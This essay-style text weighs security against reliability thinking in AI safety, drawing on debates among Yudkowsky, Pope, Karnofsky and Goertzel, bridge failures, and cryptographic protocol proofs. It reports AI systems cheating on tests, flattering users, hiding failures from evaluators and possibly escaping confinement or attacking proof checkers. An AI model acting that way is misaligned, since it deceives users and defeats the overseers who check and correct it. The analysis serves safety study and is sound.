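Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky's pessimism, doubted in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that intuitions from computer security carry over to trained models. Pope argued that someone training an AI usually faces no intelligent adversary, because the mathematics of training does not search for flaws in the developer's plan. Pope agreed that security thinking would be appropriate if the developer had already produced an AI with bad goals, since that AI would be an adversary.

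Pope also cited as progress a finding that more general training led a language model to stop relying on superficial patterns in a small set of examples and begin following the grammatical rule that researchers had intended. Both the patterns and the rule fitted the examples.

One reader replied that training is itself a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the developer's measure. This search can produce a program that tries to trick people, even though the search itself has no such aim. Pope and this reader agreed that training is not an adversary, but disagreed about how many combinations of measure and data would lead to an AI with good goals.

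Each side can point to good examples because the examples differ in whether the flaw raises the score. In Pope's grammar case, the flawed reading had no advantage in score, so training could settle on the sound one. When a flawed solution can pass the tests for a hard programming task, it does have an advantage, and training strengthens it. We can't tell from either case which situation is typical of the goals that a very capable AI would acquire.

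The risk also depends on how developers use a model. If the model produces one typical answer, that answer is flawed with probability p. If it produces N answers and a program picks the highest-scoring one, the probability of picking a flawed answer is at most N times p, even if flawed answers always score higher. With p at one in a million and 100 answers, that is at most 0.01%. Developers can therefore limit the danger by limiting the search, though this gives worse results.

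Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because each round of training changes the model that produces the next answers, so flawed answers can become more common. Rogero cites a benchmark study that linked this kind of training to more reward hacking. Pope's objection is therefore stronger for models that learn by prediction than for models that developers train heavily to raise a score.

Another critic complained that people who borrow the term "security mindset" forget that security professionals expect a working attack before they take a claimed flaw seriously. Researchers have demonstrated models exploiting tests, but not a superintelligence turning against its makers, and that demonstration might come too late to be useful.

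### Failing because of X or because of Y

A commenter on Arbital argued that developers have limited time, so when they consider extra precautions they are choosing between "failing because of X" and "failing because of Y", rather than between more work and failure. For example, a safety method could fail because it costs so much that nobody will use it, or because it has a subtle flaw that only a security expert would worry about.

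The commenter preferred to work on X first and adopt the security mindset later, once people had a better idea of which methods might work. The commenter guessed that cryptographers, too, would have done well to start by finding practical ideas for secure communication. The commenter argued that anyone who wants to put Y first should show that a project will fail unless Y is fixed, or that Y is more likely than X or easier to fix. The commenter thought that nobody had really shown this, and that attempts mostly relied on implausible claims about sudden progress.

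Suppose that X has a 90% chance of ruining a project and Y, independently, has a 50% chance. A team that can fix only one has a 50% chance of success if it fixes X and a 10% chance if it fixes Y. But if an optimizer will search for Y and has a 99.995% chance of finding it, fixing X alone leaves a 0.005% chance of success, so the team should fix Y first. The commenter's order of work is therefore right if the system meets its flaws by chance, but may be wrong if it searches for them.

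A precaution that takes little effort can be worth taking even if nobody has foreseen the harm it prevents. Arbital describes companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and began receiving misdirected replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A careful person might have foreseen this, but the companies could easily have avoided it without foreseeing it, by using an address at a domain of their own.

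Arbital also accepts that such strictness would waste money on an ordinary word processor, whose makers can wait for customers to report flaws. It recommends the strict approach for systems whose failure would be catastrophic. This only partly answers the commenter, because a precaution that makes safe AI too expensive may lead developers to build less safe AI.

### An experiment that could decide between them

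Researchers could test the disagreement by varying how hard a system searches while keeping everything else the same. They would measure how often a model's single answers are flawed, then have it choose the highest-scoring of 10, 100 and 1,000 answers and compare the flaw rates with the earlier table. If about 0.1% of single answers are flawed, a rate that rises towards 63% at 1,000 answers would mean that search is finding the flaws. A rate that stays near 0.1% would mean that the flaws are turning up by chance, and a lower rate would mean that search is removing them.

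The tasks and surroundings must stay the same throughout, or a change of conditions could look like the effect of search. The researchers also need a way to distinguish deliberate exploits from unfinished work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit only when the model's commands show that it was deliberate. Its reviewers exclude borderline cases. They do not require the model to have explained itself, because models vary greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

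Zhao and colleagues came close to this experiment by tracking the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests as agents kept improving their programs. The typical gap never disappeared, and among the worst runs it often grew. The typical gap changed little under one search strategy, which always kept the best program so far. These results are evidence against the idea that more searching fixes the problem, but the gap can reflect unfinished work as well as exploits.

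A clear result would settle the question for the systems and scores tested. If flawed answers became more common with search across many kinds of task, including tasks whose scores had been carefully refined, Pope's case against security intuitions would be much weaker. If they became rarer as models and scores improved, the reliability analogy would fit better. Neither outcome would show how an AI ranks options it cannot yet carry out, such as filling a galaxy with smiling faces.

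## Whether safety can be learned from failures

A flaw, whether exposed by chance or by a search, matters less if people can find it in a weak system and fix it before they build a strong one. Engineers have made many machines safe in this way, and several critics of the Singularity Institute saw no reason why AI should be different. They took the comparisons with bridges and software as arguments for step-by-step testing.

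### The lesson of the suspension bridge

Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering and history at Duke University, wrote many books about how engineers learn from failure. One of his main examples was the suspension bridge. In the early 19th century, wind destroyed so many suspension bridges that British engineers doubted whether one could carry trains and survive a storm. *Success & Failure* (2007), published in The Bent of Tau Beta Pi, recounts that the American engineer John Roebling instead studied the wrecks for lessons. NASA (2013) lists his remedies as heavy decks that the wind could not easily move, trusses to stiffen them and cables to steady them. His 1854 bridge across the Niagara Gorge carried trains and withstood the wind.

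Later designers treated Roebling's Brooklyn Bridge, completed in 1883, as a success to copy but, according to Salon (2012), gradually dropped the features that made it work. American Scientist's *Errors Bridge Centuries* describes how they left out first the stay cables and then the stiffening trusses. This trend ended with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which was so light and flexible that a moderate wind brought it down on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened.

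The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse is a strong example for the critics because engineers learned from it without needing a complete theory of wind and bridges before they started building. The collapse killed no people, and investigators identified wind as the cause. Engineers then added a stiffening truss to the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which had similar troubles, and many years later replaced the truss with lighter devices that steadied the deck.

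But Petroski also warned that success can mislead engineers. The Fountain Hills Times quotes him saying that a successful bridge "teaches you that that bridge works". In a lecture reported by Northwestern University (2012), he said that a few years of success can erase a century of lessons. The good record of suspension bridges came largely from heavier and stiffer bridges, much as the good record of Ariane 5's alignment routine came from slower rockets.

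Engineers also had warnings from smaller failures before the Tacoma bridge collapsed, but they did not correct the design in time. The deck moved so much that, according to HistoryNet, local people called the bridge "Galloping Gertie", and several other bridges of the late 1930s had trouble with wind. The profession could learn from the collapse because it had lost only one bridge.

### Goertzel's artificial toddlers

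In October 2010 Ben Goertzel, who had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, applied the case for experiment to AI. In his essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he rejected the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AI might do so in the worst case, but he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument that this was likely.

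In the full text, which IEET republished, Goertzel argued that the risk depends on features of AI systems that nobody had yet identified. He expected researchers to identify them over years and decades, and proposed that they proceed as follows:

1. Build early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study the ethics of these systems as well as their intelligence.
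3. Use the results to develop a theory of both.
4. Let humanity decide what to do next, which might mean building a superhuman AI, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

This is how scientists usually approach something they do not understand, but it depends on early systems staying weak enough to study. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected fairly gradual progress towards that level.

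The last step is the least convincing. Elsewhere in the essay Goertzel wrote that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, somebody would build the next system even if researchers discovered that it would be dangerous. He also pointed out that people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure. That is a good reason not to wait for a perfect theory if the danger is small, but it does not help in judging how small the danger is.

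### Karnofsky's tools

Karnofsky thought the Institute's plan was dangerous because it left no room for experiment. He imagined that the Institute had designed a Friendly AI, had a formal argument for its safety, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check it. He put the probability of disaster above 90% if the Institute then switched the AI on. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

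Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed that a small error in such an AI could be fatal. Yudkowsky concluded that its builders had to get it right the first time, while Karnofsky concluded that nobody should attempt a plan that required this.

Karnofsky's alternative was a "tool". An "agent" calculates which action would best achieve some goal and then carries it out, whereas a tool does the same calculation but only displays the action and its expected results. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best, and the driver is free to ignore it. He thought most software could work this way. Researchers could give a tool one goal after another and read its plans without letting it act. They could also extend its powers gradually. If it needed more data, it would first propose how to collect them, and people would stop reviewing a given kind of step only after finding that it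 worked as intended.

If such a tool worked as described, it would solve much of the testing problem in Yudkowsky's smiling-face example. Researchers could ask a weak AI what it would do with its own nanotechnology, read that it would fill the galaxy with tiny faces, and change its goal.

The LessWrong post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* called for the more modest approach of using imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems. Such measures are worth having wherever people can survive their failures and improve them.

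### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky later in 2012. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he allowed that tools and agents might differ somewhat in safety, but he thought a safe tool was not much easier to design than a safe agent.

One difficulty is that people may not understand an AI's plans. If Deep Blue advised you to move a pawn and you asked why, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible moves. An AI might likewise recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no one can work out how the protein will fold. The user must then trust the tool or not use it. Programmers could instruct it to prefer plans that people understand, but a program that chooses explanations by their effect on the reader may mislead, like the text-only adviser whose answer drove a patient to suicide.

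Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. One of Karnofsky's readers, a system administrator, explained that when a program answers a question reliably, the administrator lets it act on the answer with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without damage had taken long experience and many errors, and there were still surprises.

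The administrator's account supports both men. Trial and error produced useful and fairly safe programs, but people turned these tools into agents as soon as they were reliable, because checking them was a nuisance. Language models have also moved from answering questions to running programs on their own.

In response to the 90% figure, Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. He said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem and there were no penalty for wrong guesses. He therefore accepted that trial and error could succeed, but expected a wrong guess to be fatal.

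### Ten thousand successful trials

The two sides came closest to a precise disagreement in October 2013, in the conversation that Open Philanthropy published. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them for what they covered. After 1,000 successes in independent trials drawn from the same distribution, he would trust the next such trial to have less than a one in a thousand chance of failure.

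This agrees with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the 18th century. If every possible failure rate is equally likely at the start, then after n successes and no failures, the probability that the next trial fails is 1 / (n + 2). This is 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 successes and 1 in 10,002 after 10,000.

The rule assumes that the next trial resembles the previous ones. Yudkowsky objected that 10,000 runs in a simulation and one in the real world are not samples from the same distribution. Suppose there is a 10% chance that conditions have changed enough to make the record worthless, in which case the system would fail half the time. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1/10,002, or about 5.01%. Another 90,000 successful simulations would reduce it only to about 5.00%, so the developers would do better to find out whether conditions had changed.

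Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so an AI that failed whenever its surroundings changed would never become very capable. He argued that a capable AI must therefore already be robust. Yudkowsky agreed that coping with ordinary change and becoming superintelligent were similar problems at a deep level, and said this was why there was any hope at all. But he expected many things that had never changed before to change as an AI became superintelligent.

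Steinhardt's argument is strong for an AI's abilities but weaker for its goals, because experience corrects only false beliefs. An AI that had always wanted only smiles could adapt well to having nanotechnology without changing that goal.

Karnofsky wanted to leave the hard philosophical questions until researchers had better AI to help them. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky asked for a concrete plan for keeping people in control, so that he could point out how the plan would kill them. He imagined people asking an AI to design a machine to cure malaria. The AI's design would include a small second AI, labelled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the explanation would be too long for anyone to follow.

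Amodei thought people would notice, because they could ask the AI what would happen with and without that component and get two different predictions. Yudkowsky replied with a contrived example in which one sensible safeguard disables another. Asking the AI would work unless somebody had earlier forbidden it to look more than a year ahead, as a precaution against long-term scheming.

Yudkowsky and Amodei did agree that the problem would be easier if people could see how an AI works inside. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because this had proved easier, and Amodei called it the linchpin of the debate. Seeing inside a system also helps people learn from failure, because investigators who can see why it failed have a better idea of which other systems will fail.

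### Survivable and informative

People can learn from the failures of weaker systems how to make a stronger one safe only if they survive those failures and the failures reveal what would go wrong in the stronger system. Yudkowsky mostly granted that people would survive the failures of weak AIs, but doubted that these failures would reveal enough. The failure of a superintelligence would be very informative, but he thought nobody would be left to use the information. The critics expected a long middle range of systems capable enough to fail in relevant ways but too weak to do irreparable harm.

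Suppose that a powerful AI would have 20 serious flaws, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody fixes any of them, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If weaker systems reveal half the flaws and developers correct those, it falls to 65%. If they reveal 18 and developers correct those, it falls to 19%. The critics are right that incomplete learning is still valuable. But 19% would be an intolerable risk of extinction, so learning from weaker systems has to be almost complete before anyone could rely on it alone.

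Writers can take either side of this dispute whether they compare AI safety to reliability or to security. Security engineers learn from breaches as bridge builders learn from collapses. Needham's protocol was corrected after seventeen years, and OpenSSL's maintainers repaired the Heartbleed bug after researchers reported it. A writer can therefore expect an intelligent attacker and still believe in trial and error. It is also possible to compare AI with a space probe, which has no enemies, and insist that its builders have only one chance.

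The lessons do become less durable when there is an opponent who can adapt to them. A thief who finds one door locked will try the next, a problem engineers did not face when they stiffened bridges against the wind.

### What developers have learned since 2025

Developers now have the early-stage systems that Goertzel wanted to study, and hundreds of millions of people use them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days and later said that its usual tests had looked good but had not measured flattery, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Trial and error worked here as the critics expected. The failure appeared after release, most people came to no harm, and the developers could restore the old model and add the missing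 test.

Cheating on tests has been harder to correct. METR found that it persisted from the 2025 models to the 2026 models, and cheating was apparently the aim of the attacks on Hugging Face. Evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic has eliminated it in recent Claude models.

The failures of 2025 were survivable, and they gave anyone who took the cheating seriously a good idea of what later models might do with more ability and access. But the correction fell short, as it had with the suspension bridges of the 1930s. Developers knew about the fault and had strong reasons to remove it, yet it returned in a more harmful form.

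This history also counts against one of Yudkowsky's expectations. In 2013 he said that he did not expect a series of AI disasters, each somewhat larger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts, and that he would be much more optimistic if he did. Cheating on a programming test, followed by attacks on other companies' computers, looks like the beginning of such a series. He could answer that the series is weak evidence about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, and in 2025 he and Soares still maintained that humanity would get only one attempt at superintelligence. The failures that developers have corrected so far do not contradict this, because none of the systems involved could have prevented the correction.

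### Patterns that would favour each side

In the exchange on Econlib, Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty shocked" if life were still going on as usual two years after an AI became able to pass as human in a one-hour conversation, with judges free to test any human ability as hard as they liked. He thought that an AI would have to be strictly superhuman to pass. The easier versions of the test that chatbots have passed do not meet his condition. If an AI did meet it and the next two years were uneventful, that would be good evidence for the critics.

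Developers could collect evidence sooner by keeping a list of known kinds of failure and their remedies, and comparing each new model's failures with it after release. If the critics are right, most failures will be of known kinds, old remedies will keep working in more capable models, and surprises will become rarer and less serious. If Yudkowsky is right, new kinds of failure will appear whenever abilities jump, and remedies that work on weak models will not work on strong ones.

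A falling count of failures would be ambiguous by itself, because a model that has learned to hide its failures produces the same count as one that has stopped failing. Developers could check for this by planting opportunities to misbehave that the model cannot recognise as tests, and by having investigators examine its internal workings without relying on its own account. The case for learning step by step would be much stronger if developers also found fewer failures with these methods in each generation. If they instead found failures that the ordinary tests no longer caught, they would have reason to distrust the falling count.

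## What a proof of safety would establish

If people cannot learn enough from failures, they could try to prove in advance that an AI is safe. Writers who compared AI with computer chips and writers who compared it with ciphers both asked for mathematical assurance, but they had reason to expect different things from it. A chip designer's proof shows that a design meets its specification, whereas a cryptographer's proof holds only against the opponent described in its assumptions. A real opponent will look for anything those assumptions leave out.

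Reliability engineers' proofs depend on assumptions too. MIRI's *Michael Carbin on integrity properties in approximate computing* (2014), an interview with a computer scientist, discusses Rely, a programming language for reasoning about the probability that a program gives the correct result on unreliable hardware. Suppose a program performs 1,000 operations, each with an independent one-in-10-million chance of a hardware fault. The program then has about a 99.99% chance of running without a fault, and doubling the fault rate lowers this only to 99.98%. But the calculation is no use against an attacker who can cause a fault in any operation they choose.

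### The intruder whom the proof left out

Needham's own protocol is a good example, because his colleagues analysed it with a formal logic six years before anyone published the attack described earlier. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) assumed that an intruder could place a computer on every communication path and copy, alter or replay any message. They admitted this might seem extreme but thought it the only safe view. They warned that such protocols are prone to subtle errors that normal use is unlikely to reveal, and asked other researchers for ways to verify them.

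Once Alice and Bob have each other's public keys, an honest run takes three messages, each encrypted for its recipient. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, Na. Bob returns Na with a new number of his own, Nb, and Alice returns Nb.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, supplied a way to check such a protocol. Their logic tracks what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. By one of its rules, if Bob believes that only he and Alice know a secret, and he receives a message containing it that he did not send, he may conclude that Alice sent it. By another, if he also knows that the message is recent, he may conclude that Alice still believes what it conveys. Applied to the third message, the rules give this argument:

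1. Bob has only just invented Nb, so any message containing it is recent.
2. Only Bob and Alice know Nb.
3. Bob receives a message containing Nb, so Alice sent it.
4. Alice therefore believes that she is sharing her secret number with Bob.

In an otherwise favourable analysis, Burrows and his co-authors found one weakness. Nothing in the protocol showed that the public keys were current, so an intruder might replay an old key he had compromised.

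Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that Charlie could still impersonate Alice. In his attack, line 2 of the argument is false. Alice has opened a session with Charlie, so when she decrypts Nb she takes it for Charlie's number and sends it to him. The rest of the argument is valid, but Bob's conclusion is wrong. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can tell him, in Alice's name, to transfer £1,000 from her account to Charlie's.

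Alice is honest throughout this attack, but line 2 is safe only if everyone she deals with is honest too. Burrows and colleagues had written that they allowed for hostile intruders but did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants. Charlie is a hostile intruder who is also a legitimate user with his own key.

Experts disagreed about whether this made the 1989 analysis wrong. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, called it an incorrect proof. Paulson, in *The Descent of BAN*, described the attack as a disagreement about working assumptions, because the traditional threat model placed all criminals outside the system. Paulson's description is fairer to the 1989 paper, which stated the exclusion on its second page. But either way, a bank that relied on the favourable result would have lost its customer's money.

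Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice, who expects a reply from Charlie, sees Bob's name instead and stops. Lowe then modelled an intruder who was also a legitimate user. He used a program to search every possible sequence of events in a small system in which Alice and Bob each ran the protocol once. The program found no attack, and Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

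This proof also had assumptions, which Lowe listed: Charlie cannot guess keys, secret keys stay secret, and Charlie cannot alter an encrypted message before replaying it. Lowe wrote that his proof did not apply to the encryption methods that let an intruder cut one encrypted message into several valid pieces. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) later gave a proof for the repaired protocol that did not treat encryption as a perfect black box.

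Other assumptions can be much harder to notice. Paulson describes a protocol in which a trusted third party, Clarence, helps Alice and Bob prove to each other that they made a contract. Alice waits until Clarence has erased his records of one run, then reuses its identifier in another. She ends up with evidence against Bob, and he cannot get the matching evidence against her. The attack depends on Clarence erasing his records, but a formal model would probably give him unlimited storage.

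### Muehlhauser's limits on proof

Muehlhauser applied lessons of this kind to AI in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). His main example was a cipher that Michael Rabin published in 1979. It squares the message and keeps the remainder after division by a public number n, the product of two secret primes. An eavesdropper has to find a square root to read the message. Rabin proved that anyone who could do this could also factor n, which is thought to be very hard when n is large.

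The proof shows how to use a code-breaker to factor n. With n = 77, you choose 10, square it to get 100, and give the code-breaker 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the code-breaker cannot tell which one you started with. If he answers 32, you subtract 10 and get 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If he answers 45, you get 35, which shares the factor 7. If he answers 10 or 67, you learn nothing and try again with another number.

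The cryptographer Ron Rivest soon noticed that the owner of the secret key can do what the code-breaker in Rabin's proof does. An attacker who tricks the owner into decrypting a few chosen numbers can therefore use the procedure in the proof to factor n. The proof was still correct for an opponent who only listens.

Muehlhauser added that nobody had proved factoring to be hard, and that proofs can contain mistakes. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later another group broke the scheme, because the proof contained an error. A proof about a cipher's mathematics can also leave out physical effects. Attackers have recovered secrets by measuring the power a computer uses and the radiation it gives off while it decrypts.

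He concluded that no AI could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because people can never be certain that they have specified friendliness correctly or that their reasoning contains no errors. He expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, which he thought humans were notoriously bad at.

### What MIRI hoped to prove

MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because so many readers had misunderstood it. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky probably had in mind proofs about an AI's internal structure rather than its behaviour in the physical world. In a 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that the important property of a proof is that, if the axioms are consistent, a long proof is as reliable as a short one, with no independent chance of failure at each step. He didn't consider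 certainty the important property, because the axioms might be inconsistent.

If an AI rewrites itself a million times, with an independent one-in-a-million risk at each change, the total risk is about 63%, as calculated earlier. If the AI instead proves each change safe in the same formal system, and there is a 1% chance of a flaw in that system or in the program that checks the proofs, the total risk is at most 1%, whether the AI makes a million changes or a billion. This limit applies only to the property that the AI proves. If the property is "this change preserves my goals" and the goals are wrong, the AI will preserve the wrong goals just as reliably.

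Simple mathematical models of self-modifying AI also ran into a "Löbian obstacle", according to a later research overview from MIRI. The obstacle is named after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Before approving a successor, an AI needs to establish that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. But Löb's theorem implies that no consistent formal system of the usual strength can prove, in general, that everything it proves is true. The AI therefore cannot justify full trust in a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

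MIRI did not expect to verify every part of an AI. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky wanted the most rigour where a system modifies itself or chooses its policies. He was fairly relaxed about components that only form beliefs, such as a well-understood vision system. Muehlhauser similarly suggested that engineers might design only an AI's top layer of control to allow formal proof.

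In 2010, Goertzel doubted that provable Friendliness was feasible. Muehlhauser concedes a good deal to him, but also claims that a Friendly AI with a proof might work and one without a proof definitely would not. His examples support the first claim but not the second, since people successfully use many systems that nobody has proved correct, including the ciphers themselves. MIRI's research overview is more careful and treats formal proofs as especially strong probabilistic evidence.

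### Engineers on testing and proof

Muehlhauser's interviews with engineers contain a better argument for proof. In MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), Schell, who had worked on computer security in the US military, recalled the failure in the late 1960s of "penetrate and patch", a method in which testers broke into a system, repaired the holes they had used and tried again. Each repair removed only one hole, and an attacker needed just one that the testers had missed, whereas a proof can exclude every attack of a given kind.

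But engineers can seldom add a proof to a finished system. Gerwin Klein, who won awards for verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, told MIRI in 2014 that verifying code is very difficult and expensive unless it was designed for verification. He recommended modular designs that people can understand. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) reported the common view that many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent. Developers have since built their most capable systems from such methods.

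A LessWrong post, *seL4, secure operating system kernel is being open-sourced*, suggested Klein's verified kernel as part of the base for a confined AI. One reader objected that the proof showed only that the kernel worked as specified, so the specification might still be insecure, or information might leak through a side channel. Another participant agreed, but replied that the proof greatly reduces the number of places where an attacker can look. Both were right. Defenders who no longer have to search thousands of lines of code for bugs can spend their time on the specification and the hardware.

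### Cheaper proofs and the same specifications

By 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. This weakens two of the old objections, because proofs are becoming much easier to produce and a program that checks every step would probably have rejected the faulty four-page proof of 2007. The same program would have accepted Rabin's proof, because his mathematics was right and only his account of the opponent was incomplete.

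Long before today's AI systems existed, Anderson and Needham found that most of the work in using a logic was formalising the protocol, after which any bug was usually obvious. AI can also help draft a specification, but somebody still has to judge whether it describes what people want.

A powerful prover can make a bad specification more dangerous. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for the fastest program that provably outputs a list in ascending order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification and is faster than any real sorting program. The AI can supply a valid proof, and the more thoroughly it searches, the more likely it is to find this program.

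*Provably safe systems* (2023) is a current proposal for guaranteed safety and an explicit application of the security mindset to hostile AI. Its plan has roughly four stages:

1. People write down requirements, such as that an AI must never escape.
2. Researchers study what a trained neural network has learned and convert it into a formal program that they can reason about.
3. The program comes with a proof that it meets the requirements.
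4. Hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any program without a valid one.

Proofs are attractive because people can check them without trusting or understanding whatever produced them. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky had already said he would not care where a proof came from unless its source was a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its confinement. Such a superintelligence would not need to forge a proof if it could attack the checker, the hardware or the people who wrote the requirements.

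*Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), from the British government research agency ARIA, concentrates on an AI's environment. Dalrymple proposed combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world. He expected people would eventually be able to build models that experts could audit and that captured the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. In August 2026 ARIA moved this work into a wider programme called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

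Critics mainly object to inferring that what is proved about a model will hold in the real world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers' predictions about real systems are always estimates, whereas advocates of guaranteed safety promise proofs that complex AI systems will never fail in certain ways. It gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA, where an estimate that the machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less useful than a guarantee that it never will. A comment on the paper adds that proving software safe from attack is quite different from proving that it threatens nothing else. The second proof would need a specification that covers every way the software might harm the rest of the world, including through a series of steps that each look innocent.

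Supporters answer that testing cannot rule out every flaw, so defences against a very capable AI will need proofs. That is a good argument for proving what people can specify, and it does not depend on a complete model of the world. Engineers might prove that the DNA machine refuses every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. This would prevent it from making dangerous sequences only if biologists had thought of them all, which nobody can check. If the machine instead makes only sequences on an approved list, biologists can examine each entry, but the machine is less useful. Even then, a customer might order several harmless sequences and join them into a harmful one, and the proof would cover this only if someone had thought to include it in the specification.
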